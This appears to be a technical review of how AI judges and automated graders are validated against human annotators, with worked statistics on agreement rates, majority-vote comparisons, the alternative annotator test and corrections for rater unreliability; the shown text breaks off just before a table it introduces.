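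In a blind check by Nahum and colleagues, experts sided with the models on only 46% of the disputed labels. A higher rate is plausible for Land and Bikel's top 200, because current models are much more accurate and those items are the most suspicious of thousands. But the 95% figure measures agreement with GPT-5.4, and a blind human check could produce a noticeably lower one.

Ahrabian and colleagues' human check upheld 98% of the labels on 50 hard RewardBench pairs. The check and these audits cover different items, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict. Only 86 of Land and Bikel's 874 flags are on items from the original RewardBench, about 3% of the items they took from it. Even if all 86 labels were wrong, the great majority of RewardBench labels would be right.

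Ahrabian and colleagues' selection of pairs also matters, because it misses wrong labels that match reward models' preferences. In one RewardBench pair about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred response is a long list that says women are expected to take the lead in meetings, the reverse of the usual custom. The label came from GPT-4, which scored the longer answer higher. A reward model that also favors long answers would match this label, so the pair would not appear among its failures.

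The small sample could also explain some of the difference, and so could the gold labels, which the students may have seen. A direct test would show people a mix of flagged and unflagged pairs from the same benchmark, without the gold labels or the models' arguments. Neither Land and Bikel nor Song and colleagues report such a test.

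## Comparisons of judges with panels of human annotators

Many researchers leave the gold labels as they are and test whether a judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. If it does, they usually conclude that the judge can replace a human annotator. However, they often calculate the two agreement rates in different ways. When two annotators agree on 81% of items, a typical annotator can score from 81% to about 90%, depending on whose labels are used as the answer key.

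### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench annotators

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known comparison. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them all, and 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged every pair. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 85% of the time on the first question, while the annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 85% and 82%.

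The 85% is GPT-4's agreement with individual annotators, which Zheng and colleagues define as the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen annotator give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Agreement with the majority label was also 85%, although a majority should be easier to match than one person. The likely reason is that few pairs had three or more votes. When two annotators disagree, there is no majority, and the researchers give GPT-4 half a point for siding with either of them. For pairs with two votes, this produces the same score as averaging GPT-4's agreement with each annotator.

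The treatment of ties matters more. Annotators could call a pair of answers a tie, and GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once with the answers in each order. If its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 66% of the time on both the first question and the follow-up. The annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first question and 67% on the follow-up.

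Leaving out ties excludes the pairs a judge can't decide. Claude-v1, a weaker judge, also agreed with the annotators 85% of the time on the first question when ties were left out, which put it above the human rate. With ties included, its agreement fell to 54%, compared with GPT-4's 66%. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first 75% of the time. Verdicts that change when the answers are swapped count as ties, so the 85% figure excludes them.

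GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on which chatbots were compared, rising from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six chatbots ranged from LLaMA-13B, which often failed to give a usable answer, to GPT-4 itself, so many of the pairs were easy to judge.

Some of the remaining disagreements were probably annotator mistakes. When an annotator's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the annotator GPT-4's explanation. Annotators called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. However, they saw arguments only for GPT-4's side, and a persuasive explanation may have led some to give up a correct vote.

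### A recomputation with the opposite result

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reanalyzed the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that had at least two human votes, keeping ties and using the majority vote as the gold label. In this analysis, GPT-4 appeared to be far behind people, matching the label 67.1% of the time compared with their 82.7%. The best of three newer judges, Qwen 3, reached 71.9%.

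Most of this gap seems to come from counting each annotator's own vote as part of the majority. Of the 761 comparisons, 599 had exactly two votes. If the two annotators agree, both match the majority. If they disagree, each gets half a point. An annotator can therefore never score below 50% on such a pair, while an outside judge can score zero. If two annotators agree with each other at rate A, their average score against this majority is

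$$\frac{1 + A}{2}$$

With ties included, Zheng and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on 63% and 67% of votes. From these rates, the formula gives 81.5% and 83.5% agreement between an annotator and the majority, close to the 81% and 83% the paper reports. Haldar and Hockenmaier's 82.7% falls in the same range. They don't describe removing an annotator's own vote from the majority, and the numbers are consistent with leaving it in.

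If we assume that every comparison had two votes, 82.7% corresponds to about 65% agreement between two annotators. GPT-4's 67.1% and Qwen 3's 71.9% should be compared with this 65%, and both are higher.

GPT-4 still scores lower on the paper's other measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.478 among the annotators and 0.396 between GPT-4 and the annotators. Alpha never compares a label with itself, so the inflated human score can't explain this difference. The version used here also treats two opposite choices as a larger disagreement than a choice and a tie. Based on both papers, GPT-4 was roughly level with the annotators when ties are counted, and which scored higher depends on the measure.

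### How a majority vote flatters a judge

A similar mismatch can favor the judge. Suppose again that two annotators agree 81% of the time because each makes independent errors on 10.6% of the items, and that a judge has exactly the same error rate. Against one annotator, the judge scores 81%, just as another person would. The majority of three annotators is wrong on only about 3% of items, and the judge matches it when both are right or both are wrong:

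$$0.894 \times 0.969 + 0.106 \times 0.031 \approx 0.87$$

The judge is exactly as accurate as each annotator, but a researcher who compared this 87% with the 81% agreement between annotators would wrongly conclude that the judge is 6 points better. The table gives the scores for each choice of answer key.

| Answer key | One annotator | Judge with the same error rate | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
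| One other annotator | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Majority of three other annotators | 87% | 87% | 97% |
| Majority of three, including the annotator being scored | 90.5% | – | – |

An AI judge scored against the majority label of a panel should be compared with a person scored against the majority of the other annotators. Formal leave-one-out tests use this comparison. It works poorly with three annotators per item, because removing one leaves two, who often disagree and so have no majority.

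The 6-point advantage is the most that a majority of three can give at this agreement rate. It disappears if annotators disagree only on items where they are equally likely to choose either label. A judge that behaves like another annotator would then score 81% against either a single annotator or the majority. For a mixture of hard and easy items, its score against the majority lies between 81% and 87%.

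When a judge and a person are scored against the same reference on the same items, a higher score for the judge shows that it predicts an annotator's label better than another annotator does. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B, so only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that answers A matches two of the three votes. The judge can do this by giving the more popular answer, without examining the items more carefully than the people did. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on items where the popular answer is wrong.

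### Comparisons on persuasion and history

Two 2026 papers compare how often a judge agrees with the majority of human annotators with how often individual annotators agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to decide which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. To check its choices, they had 288 people each compare 10 pairs from a set of 50, which gives about 58 votes per pair. The judge matched the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two people judging the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time.

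Most of this 16-point gap arises because the judge is compared with the majority, while people are compared with each other. When two people agree 56.0% of the time, a typical participant would match the majority at most about 67% of the time, which could leave the judge only 5 points ahead. The judge's 72.0% score is based on 36 matches in 50 pairs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%.

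Comparing the judge with individual participants instead would give a similar result. If its errors were spread evenly over clear and close pairs, it would agree with a randomly chosen participant at most about 58% of the time, 2 percentage points more often than another participant would. Bamberger and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test, which favored the judge. Their result is reasonable evidence that GPT-5-mini was no worse than a typical participant on a task where people's choices were close to random.

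Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested whether chatbots repeat false accounts of contested events. One was the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, when a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Soviet Union and officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident. Three language models voted on whether each chatbot response was closer to a factual or a revisionist account, and the majority decided.

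Five people labeled 30 of the responses. The models' majority label matched the human majority label 86.2% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.724, compared with an AC1 of 0.560 between individual people. AC1 corrects for chance agreement, like kappa, but is less sensitive to one label being rare. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as the human annotators.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison. An accuracy of 86.2% and an AC1 of 0.724 imply chance agreement of 50%, so the human AC1 of 0.560 corresponds to raw agreement of about 78%. If every person had the same error rate on every item, that rate would be 12.6%. A sixth person with this error rate would match the majority of the other five 86.2% of the time, the same score as the three models.

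The whole lead could therefore come from replacing individuals with a majority. If some responses were much harder than others, the sixth person's expected score would be lower, and the models could be better than a typical annotator. The three models also had the advantage of voting as a group. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that voting helps even when the votes come from repeated runs of one model. On a test of whether summaries are faithful to their sources, voting over three runs raised one judge's accuracy from 69.8% to 72.3%.

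Ortu and colleagues report that the confidence intervals for their two AC1 values don't overlap, which is surprising for a sample of about 30 responses. With that few responses, an observed accuracy of 86.2% is compatible with a true accuracy between roughly 69% and 95%, or an AC1 between about 0.4 and 0.9, a range that includes the human value. No professional historians took part in the evaluation, so the human majority may have missed errors that a specialist would notice.

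### Annotators who saw the judge's evidence

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several people, avoided the problem with majority labels. In one scene, a parent asks the assistant to order a birthday present and keep it secret from their daughter, who later asks about the package. A language-model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks each response against several pass-or-fail criteria.

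Xiong and colleagues collected 869 labels from 11 annotators on 458 criteria. The judge agreed with individual annotators on 82.6% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.63. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other in 79.3% of 482 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.56. The paper describes the judge as statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator, which is more careful than claiming that the judge did better, since the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

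But the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before they labeled each criterion. This could raise agreement with the judge much more than agreement between people. Suppose that, without the evidence, annotators would agree with each other 79% of the time and with the judge 75% of the time. If three labels in ten then simply followed the judge, agreement with the judge would rise to

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.825$$

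Two annotators would both follow the judge on 9% of the items, exactly one would follow it on 42%, and neither would on 49%. Their agreement with each other would be

$$0.09 + 0.42 \times 0.75 + 0.49 \times 0.79 \approx 0.79$$

These rates are almost exactly the published ones, yet in this example the judge is worse than an additional annotator. The true influence of the evidence may have been much smaller, since it could also have helped people notice details in a long conversation. A second group of annotators who didn't see the evidence would show how large the effect was.

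### Judges that fall short of the panel

A mismatched comparison can understate how far a judge falls below human annotators. Lv and colleagues' best model matched 65.68% of the majority labels, which seems only about 6 points below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. Under the same assumptions as before, an expert scored against the majority of three others would get between 71% and 78%, so the model is 6 to 12 points behind a typical expert.

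AI judges can agree with each other more often than they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues analyzed 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Excluding ties, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with each other 96% of the time, but with the visitors only 83% and 84%. This would happen if both judges were accurate and the human labels were noisy, but also if the judges shared a bias.

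There is direct evidence that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 share a bias toward padded answers. Researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2. Because judges can agree through a shared bias, high agreement between them is a poor reason to blame the human labels when the judges disagree with people.

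Haldar and Hockenmaier found a clearer shortfall on SummEval, a dataset of 1,700 machine-written summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. On factual consistency, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.798 among the experts, and the best agreement between a judge and the experts was 0.726. On fluency, alpha among the experts was 0.588, while the judges' agreement with them was low and sometimes negative. Noise in the expert ratings can't explain the fluency result, because the experts agreed with each other moderately well.

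The judges' own inconsistency is a more likely cause. Their fluency ratings changed considerably when the researchers reran the same model with the same instructions. On MT-Bench, even Qwen 3, the most stable of the three judges tested, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

The level of agreement a judge must reach to match people also depends on who is on the panel. The crowd workers agreed with each other at an alpha of about 0.5 on every quality, but their agreement with the experts never exceeded 0.247. On factual consistency, the best judge was much closer to the experts than the crowd workers were. The experts' agreement with each other also changed, rising from a kappa of 0.413 in the first round of ratings to 0.713 in the second. A judge that falls short of the experts' second-round agreement might therefore have matched their first-round agreement.

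## Tests that score humans and judges in the same way

The leave-one-out comparison scores a judge and a human annotator against the same labels, which avoids the distortion in many comparisons that use different labels for each. Researchers exclude one annotator, then score both that annotator and the judge against the rest of the panel. They repeat this for every annotator. If the judge matches the remaining annotators as often as the excluded one does, it could replace that person without lowering the panel's agreement.

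### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test that a judge can pass or fail. They recommend at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. The procedure has five steps:

1. Exclude one annotator. On each item, give that annotator a score equal to the share of the other annotators who chose the same label. Score the judge's label against the same people.
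2. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge scored at least as high as the excluded annotator, and ρ_human, the share on which the annotator scored at least as high as the judge. A tie counts toward both.
3. Use a t-test to check whether ρ_judge is significantly larger than ρ_human − ε, where ε is a tolerance in the judge's favor. If it is, the judge beats this annotator.
4. Repeat the test for every annotator, with a stricter significance threshold because several tests give the judge several chances of a lucky win.
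5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the judge beats. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

For numerical ratings, the scores measure how close the judge and the excluded annotator come to the other annotators' ratings.

With three annotators and two possible labels, the test is simpler than it looks. If the other two annotators disagree, any label matches exactly one of them, so the judge and the excluded annotator tie. If the other two agree, whoever gives their label scores 1 and anyone else scores 0. The gap between ρ_human and ρ_judge is therefore just the gap between two agreement rates. Averaged over the panel, the judge needs

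$$S > A - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin, where A is the agreement between two annotators and S is the judge's average agreement with one annotator. A judge exactly as accurate as the annotators has S equal to A, so with no tolerance it would pass only by luck.

### How much the tolerance allows

Calderon and colleagues include a tolerance because a judge is much cheaper than a person. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The table shows what these values mean for three annotators who agree 81% of the time. The last column is calculated assuming that they err equally often on every item and independently of each other and the judge.

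| Tolerance | Agreement the judge must exceed | True accuracy the judge must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 89% |
| 0.10 | 71% | 77% |
| 0.15 | 66% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 61% | 64% |

Each expert on this panel is right 89% of the time, but with enough items, a judge that is right 65% of the time would pass as a replacement. If experts agree less than 70% of the time, a judge that flips a coin could pass at a tolerance of 0.2, because it matches each expert on half of the items. Calderon and colleagues' recommendation to use a smaller tolerance when agreement is low reduces the problem, but researchers still choose the value.

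The results of their own experiments depended largely on the tolerance. They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. At the suggested tolerances, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. They then varied the tolerance for four of the models. Below 0.05, all four failed on every dataset but one. Above 0.3, all four passed on every dataset except SummEval, the collection of rated summaries, and a set of picture descriptions on which one model failed. Their conclusion that language models can often replace annotators therefore depends on accepting judges that may be noticeably worse than the people they replace.

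### Small samples and weak annotators

A good judge can also fail because the sample is too small. Suppose a judge is always right and the three annotators again agree 81% of the time. With no tolerance, the judge scores higher than an annotator only on items that annotator alone gets wrong, about 4 in 50. This perfect judge would pass less than half the time with 50 items, but almost always with 100.

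Weaker annotators make a judge look better, up to a point. A judge that is right 90% of the time scores about level with annotators who are right 89% of the time, but 8 points ahead of annotators who are right 70% of the time. With even weaker annotators, the lead shrinks again because their labels are too noisy for an accurate judge to score much higher, and the result then depends more on the tolerance than on the judge. The crowd workers in Nahum and colleagues' audit agreed barely more often than chance. With annotators like these, a coin-flipping judge could pass at a tolerance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report the annotators' agreement with every result, so that readers can spot such panels.

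The test can also pass a poor judge when some labels are rare. In SummEval, 89% of the majority ratings for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. The small model Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and passed the test on this quality, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Across all four qualities, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would also pass on factual consistency. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, so that each label counts equally.

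### Judges that are right when the panel is wrong

Calderon and colleagues also prove that when the score is the share of matching labels, the best judge on their test gives the whole panel's majority label on every item. This judge always scores at least as high as the excluded annotator (ρ_judge = 1). For numerical ratings, they prove that the best judge gives the panel's average.

The proof for labels has two cases. If the excluded annotator chose the majority label, the judge and the annotator tie. If the annotator chose another label, the majority label had at least as many supporters as that label. Excluding the annotator removes one supporter from the annotator's label and none from the majority label, so the judge's label matches more of the remaining people and the judge wins the item.

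A judge can therefore get a perfect result by repeating all of the panel's mistakes. If all three annotators prefer a response with a broken web link and the judge chooses the other response because the link doesn't work, the judge loses its comparison with each annotator on that item.

Label errors do more damage when annotators make the same mistakes. If three annotators err independently and each pair agrees on 81% of items, all three are wrong on about one item in 800, and a judge that is always right leads each annotator by about 8 points. If the annotators also shared a mistake on a further 8% of items, the same judge would score no better than they do.

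When the correct answers are known, researchers can use them as the reference instead. Calderon and colleagues describe this version for studies of whether models outperform people, and they set the tolerance to zero. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. This version can credit a judge for being right when the whole panel is wrong, but it doesn't help with most of the questions developers need judges for, because those have no answer key.

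### A strict test on law exams

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applied the test with no tolerance. Its benchmark contains questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, including 2,841 that need long written answers. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) each score an answer against the professor's reference answer, and the benchmark uses the lowest score.

Three legal experts independently scored 50 randomly chosen answers from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each expert's score, and the judge's, with the average score of the other two experts. The judge's score was closer to that average than the expert's on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. All three results were statistically significant, so the judge's winning rate was 100%.

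Fan and colleagues' judge beat an expert on 71% of the answers, which would make it practically perfect if each expert's score is the answer's true score plus an independent, normally distributed error. Under that assumption, a judge that always gave the true score would win on about 70%, because the average of the other two experts also contains errors. A judge with half an expert's error variance would win on only 57%.

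Chance could explain part of this. With 50 answers, 36 wins are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 58% to 83%, and the three comparisons are not independent because they use the same answers. Fan and colleagues also tried various models and combinations as judges, apparently on the same 50 answers, and picking a judge that did well tends to make it look better than it is.

Differences in strictness probably also helped the judge. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.70, but their weighted kappa was 0.49. Kappa is lower when experts rank the answers similarly but differ in how harshly they mark or how much of the scale they use. An expert who ranked every answer correctly but gave two points less than everyone else would lose to the judge on many answers. The experts had only brief calibration instructions, while two of the researchers had refined the judge's prompt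 in a pilot study, where setting the right penalties was one of the main difficulties. The result is good evidence that the judge's scores are at least as close to the consensus as another expert's, but weaker evidence that the judge understands the law as well as the experts do.

### Human evaluators among translation metrics

Machine translation researchers have compared automatic metrics with human ratings for years. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked human raters alongside the metrics. They used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024, with translations from English into German, Chinese and Spanish and from Chinese into English. Many of the metrics are neural networks, and some prompt a language model.

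The reference for each test set was one set of human ratings from experienced annotators, who used a detailed and expensive method called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). The researchers scored both the metrics and other sets of human ratings against this reference. Some of these other human ratings were made with MQM and some with quicker methods. Each set combines the ratings of a group, because several people usually shared the work of rating a test set. The researchers kept only the texts for which the groups had no members in common, since anyone in two groups would have inflated their agreement.

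They used two measures from the field's 2024 competition. One is how well an evaluator ranks whole translation systems by their average scores. The other is how well it ranks different translations of the same text. Evaluators whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank. The table gives the rank of the best human competitor:

| Test set | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one text |
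|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 1 | 2 |
| English to German, 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 2 | 8 |

In the 2022 and 2023 test sets, human raters tied with at least one metric for first place at ranking translation systems. Metrics did better at ranking translations of the same text. For Spanish, MetricX-24-Hybrid agreed with the reference on 69.2% of comparisons, compared with 63.8% for the only human competitor, although that competitor used a quicker method than MQM. In the 2023 German set, several metrics ranked above every human competitor, including three that used MQM. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers used different human ratings as the reference.

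Proietti and colleagues still argue that it is too early to claim that metrics have reached parity with people. They suspect that the measure for translations of the same text favors metrics, because metrics give finely graded scores while people give many translations the same score. Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. In the 2023 German set, most of the human raters being tested ranked systems no better than BLEU, an old metric that counts overlapping words. That set had only 145 texts left after filtering, so the estimates may also be unreliable.

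The strongest evidence that the tests may be too easy comes from a metric that scores only how fluent a translation is, not whether it keeps the meaning of the original. The metric ranked level with a human evaluator at judging translation systems and higher at judging individual translations. A metric that ignores meaning can't be a better judge of translations in general, so this test set must contain few serious errors of meaning, or the measures must give them little weight.

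The reference ratings contain errors too, so a metric with less random error than a person can rank above people even if it detects nothing that they miss. A metric can also score higher by imitating the reference raters' habits. Proietti and colleagues point to one that had exceptionally high agreement because its developers had optimized it to match those raters.

### Judges that agree with people more than people do

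*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges of factual answers. The 1,994 answers came from AI systems, most of which had looked up documents before responding. Three annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. The judges did the same task twice, with the answer and the reference in opposite orders, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

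A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 models achieved this. The researchers then calculated each judge's average kappa with the annotators and how far it lay from the typical kappa between people:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here μ is the average kappa between pairs of people and σ is its standard deviation. The researchers called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, which was true of 23 models. They called the four models with a z above 1 "super-consistent" because these models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

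Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the four super-consistent judges. The judges may identify correct answers more reliably than an individual person does, or they may oversimplify by following the usual view and missing details that cause reasonable people to disagree. The researchers say their benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

However, the four judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, only slightly above the 0.801 between people, and sampling error could account for a difference that small. GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while another model counts as super-consistent with 0.804. The standard deviation is an unreliable unit of measurement because three annotators provide only three human pairs from which to calculate it. The number of super-consistent models also depends on the cutoff. Six would qualify at 0.5 instead of 1, and none would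 at 1.5.

The categories are also a poor measure of how good these judges are. If two labels are equally common and the annotators agree with a kappa of 0.80, a perfect judge's kappa could be anywhere from 0.80 to about 0.89. The four super-consistent judges could therefore have considerable room to improve or almost none.

### OpenAI's graders for medicine and professional work

In 2025, OpenAI released two large tests that use models as graders and compare them with experts. In HealthBench, a grader checks a chatbot's medical advice against written criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked for missing information. Physicians labeled a sample of responses as meeting or not meeting a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these labels and reports OpenAI's results for its grader, GPT-4.1. The grader's agreement with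 physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did physicians' agreement with each other. The grader's macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709.

The overlapping ranges are weak evidence that the grader and the physicians are equally good, but the labels allow a closer comparison. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, and two physicians labeling the same response disagreed roughly 22% of the time. One physician scored against another would therefore have a macro F1 of about 0.69. If OpenAI combined the labels in a similar way, GPT-4.1 predicted a physician's label about as well as another physician would.

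That is not a very high standard, because when some labels are so much more common than others, 78% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.38. A perfect judge could match an individual physician on between 78% and 87% of the labels.

Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that a few careless or unusually strict physicians had lowered the standard. Differences in how readily physicians said "met" accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. These checks can detect a physician who is consistently strict or lenient, but they would probably miss one who often clicked at random and still chose "met" about as often as everyone else.

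OpenAI's other test, GDPval, covers professional tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Experts in each occupation compare an AI model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and each comparison takes over an hour on average. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also describes an automatic grader based on GPT-5 that makes the same comparisons. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

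Both rates compare verdicts with those of individual experts, so a majority label does not inflate the grader's score. If one verdict is for the AI's work and the other is a tie, the pair gets half credit. Choosing randomly between the two pieces of work would score 50%, so the grader was 15.7 points above chance and the experts were 20.8 points above it.

This measure averages two yes-or-no agreement rates, one on whether the AI's work is better and one on whether it is at least as good. The limits on the accuracy ceiling therefore apply to it and put the ceiling between 71% and 82%. The grader scored 5 to 17 points below what a perfect predictor of the experts' verdicts could achieve, so noise in those verdicts does not explain all of its errors.

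The averages also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not assess or was likely to assess badly, for example because it had no internet access. Agreement was highest for the weakest AI models, whose work experts could easily tell from a professional's and seldom preferred. A grader that read neither version and always chose the professional's would still agree with the experts on most of this work.

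The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's most capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models tend to favor their own responses. Harder comparisons alone probably don't explain the drop, because the grader's agreement with experts was closer to the experts' agreement with each other when it assessed other companies' models. An OpenAI developer using this grader to compare the company's newest models would be relying on it where it is least accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

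## Correcting correlations with human scores for rater unreliability

Many AI judges score each response instead of choosing between two. Researchers usually check these scores by their correlation with human ratings, which rater errors lower much as label noise lowers accuracy. In the law-exam study by Fan and colleagues, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.70 on average. Under the standard assumptions, a judge that gave every answer its true score would have a correlation of about 0.84 with a single expert. Researchers can use the same mathematics to estimate a judge's correlation with error-free ratings.

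### Ratings as true scores plus errors

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, treats a rating X as the sum of a true score T and an error ε:

$$X = T + \varepsilon$$

The true score is the average rating a response would get from a very large pool of raters, so it isn't necessarily the score the response deserves. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to other raters' errors. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between responses:

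$$\rho = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Two raters' scores for the same responses correlate only because both contain T. If the raters' errors are equally large, this correlation equals the reliability of a single rating, so a team can estimate that reliability by having two people rate the same responses.

Now suppose that a judge gives scores M, and that its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. M then has the same covariance with X as with T, but X has a larger standard deviation because it also contains the rater's error. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

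$$r(M,X) = r(M,T)\,\sqrt{\rho}$$

Solving for the judge's correlation with the true scores gives the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r(M,T) = \frac{r(M,X)}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

If a judge's correlation with one of the legal experts were 0.60, its estimated correlation with the true scores would be 0.60 / 0.84, or 0.72. For a perfect predictor, r(M,T) is 1, so its correlation with the observed ratings is √ρ, which is the noise ceiling. Like the accuracy ceiling for two-way labels, the noise ceiling is higher than the agreement between two people.

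*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that a perfect essay-scoring model can agree with the average of two human ratings more closely than the raters agree with each other, although researchers have often used human agreement as the ceiling. Uto simulated 1,000 true scores and two raters, then compared the true scores, which a perfect model would produce, with the average of the two ratings. With the largest rater errors, the weighted kappa was 0.48 between the raters and 0.80 between the true scores and the average rating. The formula predicted 0.81 for the second figure, and weighted kappas are close to correlations here.

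Reliability depends on the responses as well as the raters. If the variance of the true scores is 0.7 and the error variance is 0.3, reliability is 0.70. If the same raters score responses with half as much true-score variance and make errors of the same size, reliability falls to 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54. A benchmark that compares similarly capable models will therefore have a lower noise ceiling than one that mixes good and bad models.

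### Averaging several raters

Averaging n independent ratings divides the error variance by n and leaves the true variance unchanged. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, ρₙ, from the reliability of one rating, ρ₁:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1 + (n-1)\rho_1}$$

Averaging the three legal experts' scores would raise reliability from 0.70 to 0.875, and the noise ceiling from 0.84 to 0.94.

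In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to a word. They estimated reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the differences between ratings of the same item with the differences between items. ICC(1,1) is the reliability of one rating, and ICC(1,k) is the reliability of the average of k ratings. For words shown alone, the reliability was 0.40 for one rating and 0.84 for the average of eight, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from the single-rating value.

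Participants also rated the words in sentences, some meant to weaken the association with the property and some meant to strengthen it. The average of four language models' scores correlated with the human averages at 0.73 for words alone, 0.69 in the weakening sentences and 0.64 in the strengthening ones. Kolling and colleagues divided these correlations by the noise ceilings, which raised them to 0.80, 0.81 and 0.75. Noisier human ratings could therefore explain the whole drop from 0.73 to 0.69, but only part of the drop to 0.64.

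The Spearman-Brown formula is also useful when researchers split a panel in half. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, analyzed 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They repeatedly divided the raters into two groups and found an average correlation of 0.50 between the groups' average ratings. This is the reliability of half the panel, so doubling the number of raters (n = 2 in the formula) gives a reliability of 0.67 for all 25 and a noise ceiling of 0.82.

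### Eighty raters and an automated scorer

A study of spoken English shows how an average can be very reliable even when individual ratings are not. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, tested an automated scorer on recordings of 130 English learners role-playing conversations about a part-time job. About 80 trained raters had scored each speaker's fluency from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores had a reliability of 0.979. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for ρ₁ gives the reliability of a single rater:

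$$\rho_1 = \frac{0.979}{80 - 79 \times 0.979} \approx 0.37$$

Most of the variance in a single rater's scores is therefore error, but the average of 80 raters' scores contains very little error. The noise ceiling for that average is √0.979, or about 0.99.

A single rater's correlation with this average is much lower because the rater's own scores contain errors too. The rater and the average each contribute a factor equal to the square root of their reliability, so the expected correlation is

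$$\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_n} = \sqrt{0.371 \times 0.979} \approx 0.60$$

Uehara measured an average of 0.62, close to this prediction.

The automated scorer combined five measures taken from the recording, such as the share of time spent pausing, with a fluency score from a language model. The model, DeepSeek-chat, read a transcript with statistics about the speaker's pauses. The table places the scorer among the human raters:

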